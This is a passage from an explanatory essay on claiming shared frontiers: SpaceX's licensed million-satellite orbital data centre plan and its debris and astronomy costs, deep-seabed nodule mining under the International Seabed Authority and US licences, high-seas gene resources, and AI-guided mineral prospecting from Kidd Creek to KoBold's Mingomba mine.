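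SpaceX applied for altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. The FCC allowed 500 to 1,002 km, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. A sample layout that SpaceX submitted puts about half of the satellites in near-polar orbits that keep facing the Sun. It has 44 rings, each holding more than 11,000 satellites about 4 km apart. At orbital speed, a satellite would cover that gap in about half a second.

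SpaceX calculates that the whole system would fill 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km, leaving room for several competitors of similar size. It gets this figure by adding up the volume of a tube 1 km wide around each orbit. The arithmetic is correct, and working satellites in the same ring can follow one another safely. But a rival that wants constant sunlight could not use most of the empty space, and failed satellites drift out of their tubes. If 1% of a million satellites failed in orbit, there would be 10,000 drifting objects, nearly as many as SpaceX's present fleet. At 500 km, air resistance would bring most of them down within several years, but at 1,000 km they could stay up for more than a thousand years.

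SpaceX points to its record with Starlink, which had only one dead satellite in orbit in March 2026 after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. This is strong evidence that SpaceX can run a large constellation well, but Starlink flies mostly below 600 km, where dead satellites and debris fall out of orbit relatively quickly. The FCC has postponed a decision on whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere.

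### Astronomers and the night sky

Astronomers are the most obvious prior users of the sky, but they have no legal right to a dark one, just as English gleaners had no legal right to leftover grain. Sunlight reflecting off satellites leaves streaks across telescope images. Alejandro Borlaff, Pamela Marcum and Steve Howell estimated in 2025 that 560,000 satellites would spoil more than a third of Hubble's images and nearly all of those from three other space telescopes, and Starmind alone could have almost twice that many satellites.

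SpaceX says it will aim to make the satellites too faint to see with the naked eye and will work with observatories on ways to avoid their instruments. Astronomers recommend the same target, a brightness of magnitude 7. It would protect people stargazing without a telescope much better than it would protect a large observatory, whose camera can detect objects millions of times fainter.

The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the application and said it was "disheartened and dismayed" when the FCC did not. Smith reports that the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The society replied that no other licensing agency could take them into account. SpaceX had also argued that the main US environmental law does not apply to what satellites do in space, and that other agencies already review its rocket launches. Those reviews do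 not cover satellites burning up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. If each satellite lasts about five years, some 550 would burn up each day from a full constellation, and scientists have only begun to study how the metal left behind affects the ozone layer.

### What the licence does not give SpaceX abroad

The approval lets SpaceX launch and operate its satellites under American law, but it does not reserve any altitude against operators from other countries. China, for example, could still license its own data centres in the same orbits.

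It does not give SpaceX international priority either, because that depends on when the United States files with the ITU. Under FCC rules, a licence does not guarantee protection from foreign transmissions until the ITU's procedures are complete. Even within the United States, CircleID notes, Starmind must accept interference from other operators and stop transmitting if it causes harm. SpaceX could accept those terms easily because it wants radio only as a backup.

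The ITU regulates radio and sets deadlines for radio filings, but it does not license lasers, and nobody allocates room in low orbit. A constellation that communicates almost entirely by laser could therefore lose most of its ITU filing and keep flying.

The United States is still answerable for Starmind. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that the country is internationally responsible for what SpaceX does in space and must pay "due regard" to other countries' interests. He thinks decisions with global effects should not rest on one country's licensing process. But no court or agency has defined how many satellites due regard allows, and another government would struggle to show that any one of a million satellites violated its rights.

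SpaceX's hold on these orbits would come mainly from occupying them first. A later operator would be free to enter them but would have to plan every launch and manoeuvre around hundreds of thousands of satellites. SpaceX also has the largest fleet of reusable rockets, and even Amazon has bought launches from it. Smith reports that nine companies plan orbital data centres, five of them American, and that the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's.

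### Would data centres in orbit pay?

A rough calculation shows why launch prices matter. Suppose a satellite weighs 10 kg for each kilowatt of computing power. On Earth, running a kilowatt continuously for five years takes 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $3,100 at 7 cents each. Launching 10 kg costs $15,000 at $1,500 per kilogram, but only $3,000 at $300. In 2025, Google researchers estimated a somewhat lower break-even price of about $200 per kilogram and thought launch prices might fall that far in the mid-2030s.

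Satellites running AI chips get free sunlight but still have other costs. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all the heat its chips produce. At 60°C, a megawatt of chips needs roughly 800 square metres of two-sided radiator, before allowing for heat from the Sun and the Earth. Broken chips are hard to replace. AI hardware also costs tens of thousands of dollars per kilowatt, far more than the electricity it uses, which limits how much free power can save.

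The stronger commercial argument is speed. Data centres on Earth can wait years for a grid connection or planning permission, and a company that can launch its own data centres avoids both. SpaceX has nonetheless warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026). The first satellite is not due until 2033, so SpaceX can hold permission for a million satellites while it waits to find out whether they are viable.

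### Charging for room in orbit

Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine argued in 2020 that low orbit has the usual problem of open access, because operators ignore most of the collision risk they create for others. Better tracking or debris removal would make the orbit safer, but that would attract more satellites until the risk rose again.

"Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry" proposes an annual fee on every satellite, equal to the damage it is expected to do to other operators. The paper estimates the fee by combining a model of how debris accumulates with a model of how many satellites companies launch at a given level of profit. The best fee rises by 14% a year, to about $235,000 per satellite in 2040. With the fee, the satellite industry would be worth about $3 trillion in the long run, compared with $600 billion without it. The gain comes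 from having fewer satellites in orbit, so that they collide and need replacing less often.

These figures predate most of Starlink, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the amounts. The model assumes that operators are small, but SpaceX owns most of the working satellites and would suffer from much of the debris it caused. It therefore has more reason than a small operator to avoid creating debris, but no reason to consider the losses of astronomers or of companies that have not yet launched. An annual fee of $235,000 on each of a million satellites would total $235 billion, but the right fee for an orbit that crowded would be different, and higher if most of the satellites flew near 1,000 km.

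In *Greenhouse gases reduce the satellite carrying capacity of low Earth orbit* (2025), William Parker, Matthew Brown and Richard Linares calculated how many satellites could fly without debris growing out of control. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools and shrinks the upper atmosphere, which leaves less air to drag debris down. They found that by 2100 emissions could reduce the capacity below 1,000 km by half to two-thirds.

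In 2025, Sarah Thiele and colleagues estimated that if satellites suddenly lost the ability to steer, for instance in a severe solar storm, two objects would collide in less than a week, compared with several months in 2018. Such a long failure is unlikely, but the estimate shows how much safety now depends on constant manoeuvring. Starlink satellites made about 145,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025. If the number of satellites in a region rises tenfold, the number of pairs that could collide rises about a hundredfold, unless operators arrange their orbits to keep them apart.

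Governments could use a capacity estimate to cap the number of satellites as well as to set a fee, and could then auction places under the cap, as they do with spectrum. American law currently forbids the FCC to auction orbits or frequencies used for international satellite services, partly because operators feared having to pay in every country they served. Rao and colleagues suggested that each country could collect the fee from its own operators, as long as every country charged the same rate. A country that didn't take part could attract companies that wanted to avoid the fee, as Tonga attracted companies that wanted orbital positions.

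## The deep seabed

More than half of the ocean floor lies beyond national jurisdiction. No country owns this deep seabed, just as none owns an orbit, but most countries have agreed on who should benefit from it. A 1982 treaty made its minerals common heritage, so a company needs international permission to mine them and must pay for what it takes. Nobody has mined there commercially yet, but the United States, which never joined the treaty, is preparing to license mining on its own authority.

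### Nodules and the machines that gather them

Polymetallic nodules are dark lumps, often the size of a potato, that lie loose or half-buried on the ocean floor. They form as metals from the surrounding seawater and mud build up around a core such as a shark's tooth. Most grow between a few millimetres and a couple of centimetres every million years. A typical Pacific nodule is more than a quarter manganese, with just over 1% each of nickel and copper and about 0.2% cobalt.

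The main target is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. It covers 4.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than the European Union, at depths of 4,000 to 6,000 metres, according to Clifford Chance's *The race to mine the seabed* (2026). S&P Global (2025) reports a US Geological Survey estimate that the zone holds more cobalt and manganese than all known deposits on land.

The largest test so far took place there in 2022. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and its partner Allseas lowered a tracked vehicle about 4,300 metres to the seabed. Its water jets loosened the nodules and the top few centimetres of mud. The vehicle blew most of the mud out behind it and sent the nodules into a pipe, where compressed air lifted them to a ship. The ship pumped the leftover water and fine sediment back into the sea at a depth of about 1,200 metres.

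In the 2022 test, the vehicle collected about 4,500 tonnes of nodules, of which more than 3,000 tonnes reached the ship. The best-known earlier test, in 1978, lifted about 800 tonnes. A commercial mine might need to lift 3 million tonnes a year, which is as much every nine hours as the whole 2022 test lifted. The test showed that the method works, but not that the machinery can run for months at a time.

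Impossible Metals, an American start-up, wants to use autonomous robots instead. Each robot would hover above the seabed and use cameras and AI software to find nodules with no visible animals on them. It would pick those up with mechanical arms and carry them to the surface, so the system would need no pipe and would stir up much less mud. The company has tested prototypes but has not gathered nodules on a commercial scale. If each robot brought up four tonnes at a time and made four trips a day, a mine producing 3 million tonnes a year would need more than 500 robots.

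Selective picking can't avoid all the damage. About half of the larger animal species scientists have observed in the zone need the nodules as a hard surface to live on. A robot can leave a nodule that has a sponge on it, but sponges can't later settle on the nodules it takes. Its cameras also can't detect the smallest animals.

### Pardo's proposal

Under the 1958 convention that let Norway claim its oil, a coastal state's rights to the seabed extended as deep as anyone could exploit it. As machines improved, coastal states might have divided the whole ocean floor among themselves. On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the few countries with the technology would take the seabed for themselves. He proposed that governments declare it the common heritage of mankind and set up an agency to control its use.

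Pardo thought the agency could soon have at least $5 billion a year to spend on poor countries. He assumed that national claims would stop at a depth of 200 metres or 12 nautical miles from shore, which would have put a lot of offshore oil and gas under the agency's control. But during the 1970s coastal states extended their claims to 200 nautical miles and sometimes farther. They kept nearly all the offshore oil, and the common heritage consisted mostly of nodules that nobody could yet mine at a profit.

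The UN General Assembly endorsed Pardo's principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with the United States in favour. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took effect in 1994, made it binding. Under the convention's rules, which IISD summarises in its meeting record *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), no state may claim any part of the international seabed, and members must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard for developing countries. The 1979 Moon Agreement uses similar language, but few states have joined it.

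The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, applies the rules. It has more than 170 members and a 36-seat council that includes large investors, consumers and producers of the metals as well as developing countries. Its commercial arm, the Enterprise, could one day mine on behalf of humanity but so far has only an interim director. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has been negotiating rules for mining itself since 2014.

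### Two sites of equal value

The treaty's designers wanted to stop the first companies from taking all the best ground. When a company or state agency from a richer country applies to explore for nodules, it must offer an area large enough for two mines, divided into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority chooses one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant gets the other.

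The rule works like letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice. If the applicant offers one site worth 60 and another worth 40, the Authority takes the better one, so the applicant does best by making them equal. The applicant must also hand over its survey data, which saves a developing country the cost of exploring the reserved site. The rule comes close to a literal version of Locke's requirement to leave "enough, and as good" for others.

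An applicant can still gain if it understands the data better than the Authority does. It could divide the area so that the poorer site looks slightly more valuable in the survey, and the Authority would then choose it. Better software for interpreting surveys would make this easier, unless the Authority had equally good software.

The Authority also uses diligence rules, but they work slowly. Contractors exploring for some minerals have to hand back part of their area, and in 2026 a German government institute gave up 75% of a site it had explored for metal sulphides. IISD reports that many contractors are spending much less on exploration than planned, and that the contractors blame the lack of mining rules. They still keep priority over their sites while they wait.

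### Why the technology transfer rule disappeared

A reserved site is worth little to a country that cannot reach it, as many countries had found with their reserved satellite positions. The 1982 treaty therefore required contractors to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise asked for it and could not buy an equivalent on the open market. A developing country applying for a reserved site could make the same demand. The obligation would have lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

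Supporters saw the rule as the only way for poorer countries to take part as miners instead of waiting for a share of someone else's profits. Mining companies objected that it would force them to equip their competitors. A fair price for the machines might not have compensated them, because the leader's gain in the racing example came entirely from its rivals' higher costs.

The United States voted against the treaty in 1982, partly because of this rule. It also objected to limits on how much metal companies could mine and to a requirement that member states help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Most other industrial countries stayed out too. By the early 1990s metal prices had fallen and nobody was close to mining, so developing countries had less to lose by compromising.

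The 1994 Agreement removed all three provisions. The Enterprise and developing countries must now get technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and the Authority can only ask contractors to cooperate. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved the treaty.

### How The Metals Company reached the reserved sites

Developing countries now had access to good sites but no machines to mine them. This created an opportunity for foreign companies, which can apply for a reserved site if a developing country sponsors them. In 2011 Nauru Ocean Resources, or NORI, obtained about 75,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed with the sponsorship of Nauru, a Pacific state of about 12,000 people that now calls itself Naoero. Tonga Offshore Mining received a similar area under Tonga's sponsorship the following year. Both are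 now subsidiaries of The Metals Company.

The company thus gained access to sites that other countries' contractors had already surveyed. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Authority officials had given company executives data on reserved sites before the company obtained its contracts. The Authority and the company denied wrongdoing. Greenpeace International's *Corporate Capture of the Deep Sea* (2026) presents the arrangement as part of a corporate "playbook" for gaining access to the seabed.

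Nauru and Tonga chose to sponsor these companies and otherwise had little prospect of earning anything from the sites. But their share was small. Under a 2021 agreement, since renegotiated, Tonga was to receive $2 per tonne of nodules. A mine producing 3 million tonnes a year would have earned it $6 million annually, or about $60 per Tongan. Tonga had tried something similar with its satellite positions.

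A sponsoring state is also supposed to supervise the company. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court, advised that rich and poor sponsors have the same duty of care, but that a state that fulfills this duty does not have to pay for damage the company causes. Under the treaty, a sponsor is expected to have "effective control" over the company in some cases, but the members of the Authority still haven't agreed on what that means.

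In June 2021 Nauru used its position to press for mining by invoking a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The members missed the deadline and still haven't finished the rules.

### What a royalty would pay each country

One option negotiators have considered is a royalty of 2% of the value of the metals in the first years of mining, rising to 6% later. A mine that gathered 3 million tonnes of nodules a year, with $500 worth of metal in each tonne, would have an annual output worth $1.5 billion. The table divides the royalty equally among 170 countries, although the members haven't decided how to share it.

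| Mines and royalty rate | Total royalty a year | Per country | Per country after the Authority's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mine, 2% | $30m | $176,000 | $86,000 |
| One mine, 6% | $90m | $529,000 | $439,000 |
| Ten mines, 6% | $900m | $5.3m | $5.2m |

The last column deducts about $15 million a year, half the two-year budget the Authority's secretary-general proposed for 2027–28. Supervising mines would cost more than that, so the real payments would be lower. With one mine and a 6% royalty, the total comes to about a cent per person on Earth.

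The company would also pay tax to its home or sponsoring state, and negotiators are discussing an extra charge for companies that pay little tax. Even so, the rates are low compared with the 78% of oil profits that Norway collects. A high royalty might prevent an untested industry from starting, so the Authority could start with a low rate and raise it once it knew what mining cost, as Norway did after the discovery of Ekofisk.

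Countries that mine the same metals on land could lose more than the royalty brings in. At the July meeting, the conservation group Oceans North cited a study that estimated their losses at $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which produces most of the world's cobalt, would be especially exposed. The treaty provides for a commission to assess such losses and a fund to help the affected countries, but in July the council again failed to agree on how to elect the commission.

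### The American licences

In 1980, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. It lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) authorise American companies to mine nodules in international waters. Under the Act, the United States claims no sovereignty over the seabed and treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. When two applications overlap, the one filed first normally has priority.

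*Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, NOAA's explanation of the process, distinguishes an exploration licence, which covers surveys and test mining, from a commercial recovery permit, which lets a company gather nodules for sale. The defence company Lockheed Martin has held two exploration licences since 1984 without mining anything. As of July 2026, NOAA had never issued a recovery permit.

The Act taxed nodules at 0.75% of their metal value and set the money aside to share with other countries under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990. An American mining company would still pay ordinary company tax, but it would owe nothing to other countries.

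President Trump revived the Act on 24 April 2025 with an executive order directing agencies to process applications faster. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. In January 2026 NOAA introduced a combined application for the licence and the permit, so companies no longer have to finish exploring before they apply to mine. The Metals Company then filed for about 65,000 square kilometres, more than twice the area of Belgium.

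Conservation groups sued on 30 September after NOAA certified the company's exploration application, an early step towards a licence. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the agency had not made any of the relevant documents public, including studies of environmental effects. The company said on 9 November that it expected NOAA to decide on the licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

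The legal dispute is about whether the common heritage principle binds a country that never joined the treaty. A treaty ordinarily binds only its members, and the United States has maintained since 1980 that seabed mining is open to all. Its opponents answer that nearly every other country has accepted the principle, which makes it part of general international law, and that the United States voted for it in 1970. No international court has settled the question. In a 2017 notice quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, NOAA warned that an American company's rights "are not secured internationally".

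### Two registers for one seabed

The executive order set off a rush of applications. According to Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific’s high seas now rival the area* (2026), the areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone that companies have applied for or obtained under American law together equal about half the area the Authority has designated for mining there. Companies filed most of these applications within about 18 months, whereas the Authority has been issuing exploration contracts for 25 years.

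Some of the American claims overlap with the Authority's contracts and with one another, as The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) explains. Others overlap with sites the Authority has reserved for developing countries, by about 80,000 square kilometres according to delegates in July.

Many of the applicants may never mine. In E&E News' *Dot com boom*, the deep-sea ecologist Andrew Thaler compares them to the internet companies of the 1990s, some of which succeeded, like Amazon, while others failed, like Pets.com. Marianas Variety's *The new US deep sea mining rush* reports that one newcomer, SeaX, plans to collect environmental data for two years before it seeks a permit to mine. But even a claim that is never mined can keep other American companies off a site.

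An American permit does not bind a Chinese or Belgian company, nor does a contract from the Authority bind an American one, so two ships could arrive at the same field, each with permission that the other's government rejects. The Metals Company has reduced this risk for itself by applying in the United States for areas that its subsidiaries hold under contracts with the Authority. Greenpeace complained in July that the subsidiaries had gathered the data for the American application while working under those contracts.

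Earlier in 2026, the Authority's secretary-general asked all 21 contractors about anything that might put them in breach of their obligations. NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining challenged the inquiry at the Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July the chamber ordered the Authority to explain the procedure that led to the inquiry, and told both sides not to make the dispute worse. At the same session, the Authority's council extended NORI's exploration contract without deciding whether the company had complied with it. Refusing might have left the company relying entirely on the United States, while the extension lets it keep a claim in both systems.

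At their July meeting, the Authority's members all reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining on the international seabed. They could not agree to ask the chamber about the legal consequences of mining outside the treaty, and they did not finish the mining rules. By the end of the meeting, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause. The United States attended as an observer and said it had not approved any applications.

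Treaty members may have more influence over the companies that an American miner depends on. Allseas, which owns the ship used in the 2022 test, is based in Switzerland, a treaty member. The treaty forbids members to recognise mining rights acquired outside its rules, and campaigners argue that members must therefore stop their own companies from taking part. If the governments of shipowners, refiners and buyers accepted that argument, a company with an American permit might struggle to find a ship or sell its metal.

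### The American Samoa auction

The seabed within 200 nautical miles of American Samoa is under United States jurisdiction, so the common heritage rules do not apply there. On 19 November 2026 the federal government auctioned two leases covering 31.5 million acres, an area almost the size of England. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a private company bid $6 million for all of it, about 19 cents an acre. Homesteaders in the 1860s paid about 11 cents an acre in fees, though they got title to their land if they farmed it.

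The company, Wetstone U.S. Ventures, was the only bidder, so the low price may reflect a lack of competition. The seabed there may also be worth very little, since nobody has shown that mining it would be profitable and the winner could lose the leases in court. The government could have waited for more bidders or started with a few small blocks, as Norway did once it knew it had oil. The leases would let the company map and explore the seabed, but not mine it without further permission.

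Three days before the sale, federal judge Jill Otake ruled that the government had broken the Endangered Species Act. According to the ruling, quoted in *Federal judge rules against administration in American Samoa seabed mining lease* (Williams, 2026), the fisheries agency had considered the effects of the sale itself but "did not even attempt to consider" what might follow it. The government went ahead with the sale, saying it had completed the required review the day before. A lawyer for the groups suing said such reviews usually take months.

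Otake is now hearing a case that could cancel the sale. On 25 November she also ruled against the government over a planned sale near Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands (Samoa News' *How the courts could still sink Trump’s deep-sea mining plans*, 2026).

American Samoa bans seabed mining within three nautical miles of its shores, but the federal government controls the area it auctioned. On the day of the sale, the territory's Republican delegate to Congress, Amata Coleman Radewagen, opposed mining anywhere in the surrounding 200-mile zone. The governor, who had opposed the leases, welcomed the auction. American Samoans can't vote for president, and their delegate can't vote on the final passage of bills. People who fish around American Samoa depend mostly on the courts, unlike Norwegian fishing crews, whose parliament needed their votes.

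### Mining now or waiting

Supporters of mining argue that the world needs more nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, and that getting them from the seabed would spare forests and people on land. Nodules lie on top of the seabed, so collecting them doesn't require blasting rock or relocating villages. At 15 kilograms of nodules per square metre, a mine producing 3 million tonnes a year would clear about 200 square kilometres annually. Over 20 years that comes to less than 0.1% of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, although drifting sediment would affect a larger area.

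Seabed mining spares land only if it replaces mines there. That would happen if the extra metal lowered prices enough to close some of them, but the countries that depend on those mines would then lose income. If the mines stayed open, the damage at sea would add to the damage on land. Future demand for nickel and cobalt is also uncertain, because many electric cars now use batteries without either metal.

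Republicans on the House Committee on Natural Resources (2026) focus on China, which holds more exploration contracts than any other country. They want American companies to mine the seabed so that China cannot use its control of minerals to pressure the United States. Nodules would provide a new source of ore, but China refines most of the world's cobalt and battery-grade manganese. The United States and its allies would need their own refineries before the ore made them much less dependent on China.

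The case for waiting is that mining could do damage that lasts for decades or longer. In a 2025 study paid for by The Metals Company, Eva Stewart and colleagues examined animals living in the mud at the site of the 2022 test. Two months after the vehicle passed, its tracks had 37% fewer animals and 32% fewer species. Where only sediment had settled, the number of animals did not clearly fall, but the mix of species changed. Daniel Jones and colleagues returned to a 1979 test site after 44 years and found that some animals had come back, but the tracks were still visible and larger animals that live attached to the seabed were still scarce. Both tests were far smaller than a commercial mine would be.

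People already use the waters above the nodules too. Pacific Islanders fear that sediment from mining will harm tuna, and many regard the ocean as sacred. Vanuatu has asked the Authority's members to study the effects on tuna fishing before they decide. The Lowy Institute's *Fault lines beneath the blue Pacific* describes a split among Pacific governments, some of which expect to earn money from mining while others want a moratorium.

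Delaying mining would cost most countries little at the royalty rates now under discussion. The nodules will still be there in 20 years, when scientists will know more about the damage and selective robots may have been shown to work. The main losers would be sponsoring states such as Nauru and companies that have already invested. They would lose more if new batteries reduced the price of the metals in the meantime. But a moratorium by the Authority's members would not bind the United States. Congress could impose its own, and Keating-Bitonti (2026) describes a bill that would stop NOAA from issuing licences and permits for seabed mining.

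### Genes from the high seas

Deep-sea organisms also carry genes that may be useful in medicines, enzymes and cosmetics. A company can exploit a gene from a sponge without taking all the sponges, and once a laboratory has published the sequence, anyone can copy it. Laboratories therefore don't need exclusive areas the way mining companies do. But few countries can afford deep-sea research ships, and a company can patent what it develops. In 2018 Robert Blasiak and colleagues found that one company, BASF, had registered 47% of the marine gene sequences that appeared in patents, although many of the species the sequences came from also live in national waters.

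Governments argued for decades over whether these genes were common heritage or free for anyone to take. The high seas treaty of 2023, which took effect in January 2026, mentions both common heritage and the freedom of scientific research. Researchers must give notice before they collect samples in international waters, and must later make the samples and sequence data available through public collections and databases. The treaty also requires richer members to help poorer ones obtain technology and training, but on agreed terms rather than through the forced sales that rich countries rejected in 1982.

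Each developed country that joins must pay into a fund every year, whether or not anyone finds anything valuable. It pays half as much as it contributes to the treaty's budget, so if developed members together contributed $8 million to the budget, they would pay another $4 million into the fund. This is little money, but payments can start before anyone sells a product, and nobody has to trace a drug back to a particular sponge. The members will hold their first conference in early 2027 and may later add payments based on sales.

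## Deep ore bodies on land

Almost every ore body on land already has a legal owner, unlike the deep seabed, where governments disagree over who may license mining. But at first nobody knows where the ore is, and whoever works that out can buy the ground cheaply or file a claim to it before anyone else does. The finder then needs a way to reach the ore, which may lie a kilometre or two down in rock too hot to touch. Better prospecting software and mining robots are making more of this ore viable to mine.

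### Who owns what lies underneath

English common law gave a landowner everything under his land except gold and silver, which belonged to the Crown. In the United States, private landowners own the gold and silver too, and can sell the minerals separately from the surface. In most other countries, the state owns the minerals, regardless of who uses the land above. This is the law in Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which sell companies permits to explore and then to mine. On American federal land, the Mining Law of 1872 still lets prospectors claim what they find.

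These rules determine whom a well-informed company has to pay. A private owner can refuse to sell, but may not know what is under the land. A state can collect taxes and royalties later, when everyone knows what the ore is worth. Under the claim system, the federal government collects no royalty.

### Kidd Creek

Texas Gulf Sulphur, an American company, began surveying eastern Canada from the air in March 1959, according to the case-brief site LexPlug. Its aircraft carried instruments that detected unusually conductive ground. Copper and zinc ores are often conductive, but so are graphite and wet clay, so most readings were false alarms. Engineering & Mining Journal reports that the company drilled 65 of these conductive spots in Ontario and Quebec, ran short of money and told its geologist in Timmins, Ontario, to stop.

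One promising anomaly lay about 10 miles north of Timmins, on land owned by the estate of Murray Hendrie. In June 1963 Texas Gulf paid the estate $18,000 for a two-year option and promised it 10% of the net profits from any mine, according to The Northern Miner's *The Kidd Creek Saga*. In November the company drilled this anomaly, its 66th, and hit about 200 metres of rich copper and zinc ore.

The ore body probably extended under land that Texas Gulf did not control. According to a court opinion on the legal site Cetient, the company stopped drilling, camouflaged the site and drilled one more hole where it expected no ore, to produce a barren core. It then bought the other three-quarters of the tract. Drilling resumed at the end of March 1964, and on 16 April the company announced a find of at least 25 million tons of ore. By then its shares had risen to about $36, from about $17 when drilling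 began.

Several executives and employees had bought shares or options in the meantime. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), a federal appeals court in New York held that the first drill core was important enough that anyone who knew about it had to either disclose it or refrain from trading the company's stock. The SEC Historical Society says the case set the leading rule on insider trading for the next decade. But the judges accepted that the company had a good business reason to keep the discovery secret while it bought land.

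The ruling therefore protected people who had sold shares, but not people who had sold land. Courts had long held that a buyer didn't have to tell a seller about minerals under the property, as long as he didn't lie. Lord Thurlow, England's Lord Chancellor, used almost exactly this example in 1788. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman defended the rule in 1978 by arguing that nobody would pay for surveys if they had to give away the results before buying.

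The rule can cost a seller millions of dollars. Suppose one plot in a thousand has ore worth $100 million under it, so the chance of ore adds $100,000 to the value of an ordinary plot. A company's survey then raises the chance for one plot to one in four, which makes it worth $25 million. The company can offer $200,000, and an owner who doesn't know the survey results will think the price is generous. The Hendrie estate avoided most of this problem because its 10% share of the profits would grow with the size of the discovery.

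Canadian courts also heard disputes between companies. Texas Gulf had shared some of its airborne data with Leitch Gold Mines under a contract that gave Leitch 90% of any discoveries in an area marked on a hand-drawn map. Leitch sued for Kidd Creek and lost. In a later case at Hemlo, also in Ontario, a small company called Corona showed its drilling results to a larger one, Lac, without asking it to keep them confidential (Engineering & Mining Journal, 2018). Lac then bought the neighbouring property, and in 1989 Canada's Supreme Court made it hand the mine there over to Corona. An explorer can thus have a claim against a rival that misuses its knowledge, while a landowner usually has no claim against the explorer.

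### How software picks a drilling target

Prospecting software typically divides a region into small cells and records what is known about each, such as surface rock type, magnetism, gravity, soil chemistry and the contents of old drill cores. It learns which combinations of these occur near known deposits, then scores every other cell by how closely it matches those combinations.

Deep ore is hard to find this way because its signals are faint. The gravity signal of a compact ore body falls with the square of its depth, so a body at 1,600 metres produces one-sixteenth of the signal it would at 400 metres. Most known deposits are also shallow, so the software has few deep examples to learn from.

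Deposits are so rare that even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cells contain a deposit, and the software flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the empty cells, or 4,995. A company would then have to test about 57 flagged cells for each deposit it found. With the technology of 1963, Texas Gulf had to test 66 to find one.

KoBold Metals, a Silicon Valley company whose backers include Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, also uses AI to choose where drilling would give it the most information. According to Africa Legal, KoBold analysed all the historical data on a Zambian site together, then drilled where its models were uncertain instead of on a regular grid. If 95 of 100 equally likely models predict ore at one spot, drilling there will rule out fewer than ten models on average, while drilling where the models split evenly will rule out 50.

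### KoBold in Zambia and Congo

The Zambian site is Mingomba, in the country's old copper-mining region. Earlier owners had found copper there before KoBold bought into the project in December 2022. Mining Weekly (2026) reports that KoBold then discovered a highly concentrated resource about 1,700 metres down. KoBold Metals' *Breaking Ground at Mingomba* describes a groundbreaking ceremony on 29 April 2026 with ZCCM-IH, the state's mining investment company, which holds 20%.

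KoBold estimates that Mingomba contains 247 million tonnes of ore with 3.64% copper, or about 9 million tonnes of copper. The planned mine would produce 300,000 tonnes of copper a year, so the deposit would last about 30 years if none were lost. The company has not published a report that meets industry standards for declaring a resource, though Africa Legal notes that the *New York Times* saw an independent assessment confirming the scale. Texas Gulf's shareholders could sue over what their company concealed, but KoBold's shares do not trade on an exchange, so it has no similar duty to inform the general public.

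Mingomba doesn't yet have a shaft. KoBold expects to start sinking one in early 2027 and to produce copper in the early 2030s, according to Open Zambia's *KoBold Metals Pushes Forward on Zambia's $2.5bn Mingomba Copper Mine*. AI may have improved the map of the ore, but the mine will still cost between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion. *KoBold starts work on $2.3B Zambia copper mine* reports that construction began before the engineering studies were complete. The surrounding ground is exceptionally wet and will need large-scale pumping (Miningmx's *KoBold breaks ground on giant Zambia copper mine*).

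KoBold is looking for lithium in Congo. The government signed an agreement with the company in July 2025 and granted it seven exploration permits that summer, several of them around Manono, an old tin-mining town with one of the world's largest lithium deposits. In 2026 KoBold announced plans to spend at least $50 million exploring (Billionaires.Africa's *Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos-backed KoBold Metals breaks ground* (2026)). Congo's mining code entitles the state to at least 10% of a company that gets a mining permit, but an exploration permit doesn't give it a share in a mine. KoBold has not yet announced a deposit in Congo that it can mine.

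Mingomba is good evidence that AI can help a company understand a deposit in a known copper district. It is much weaker evidence of how often AI finds new deposits, because KoBold has not published a full list of the targets it tested and abandoned. Researchers would need results from about 1,500 targets chosen with AI and another 1,500 chosen without it to show reliably that AI had doubled a success rate of one in 66. They would also have to agree on what counts as a success, since far more drill holes hit metal than lead to a mine.

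### Who gets the old maps

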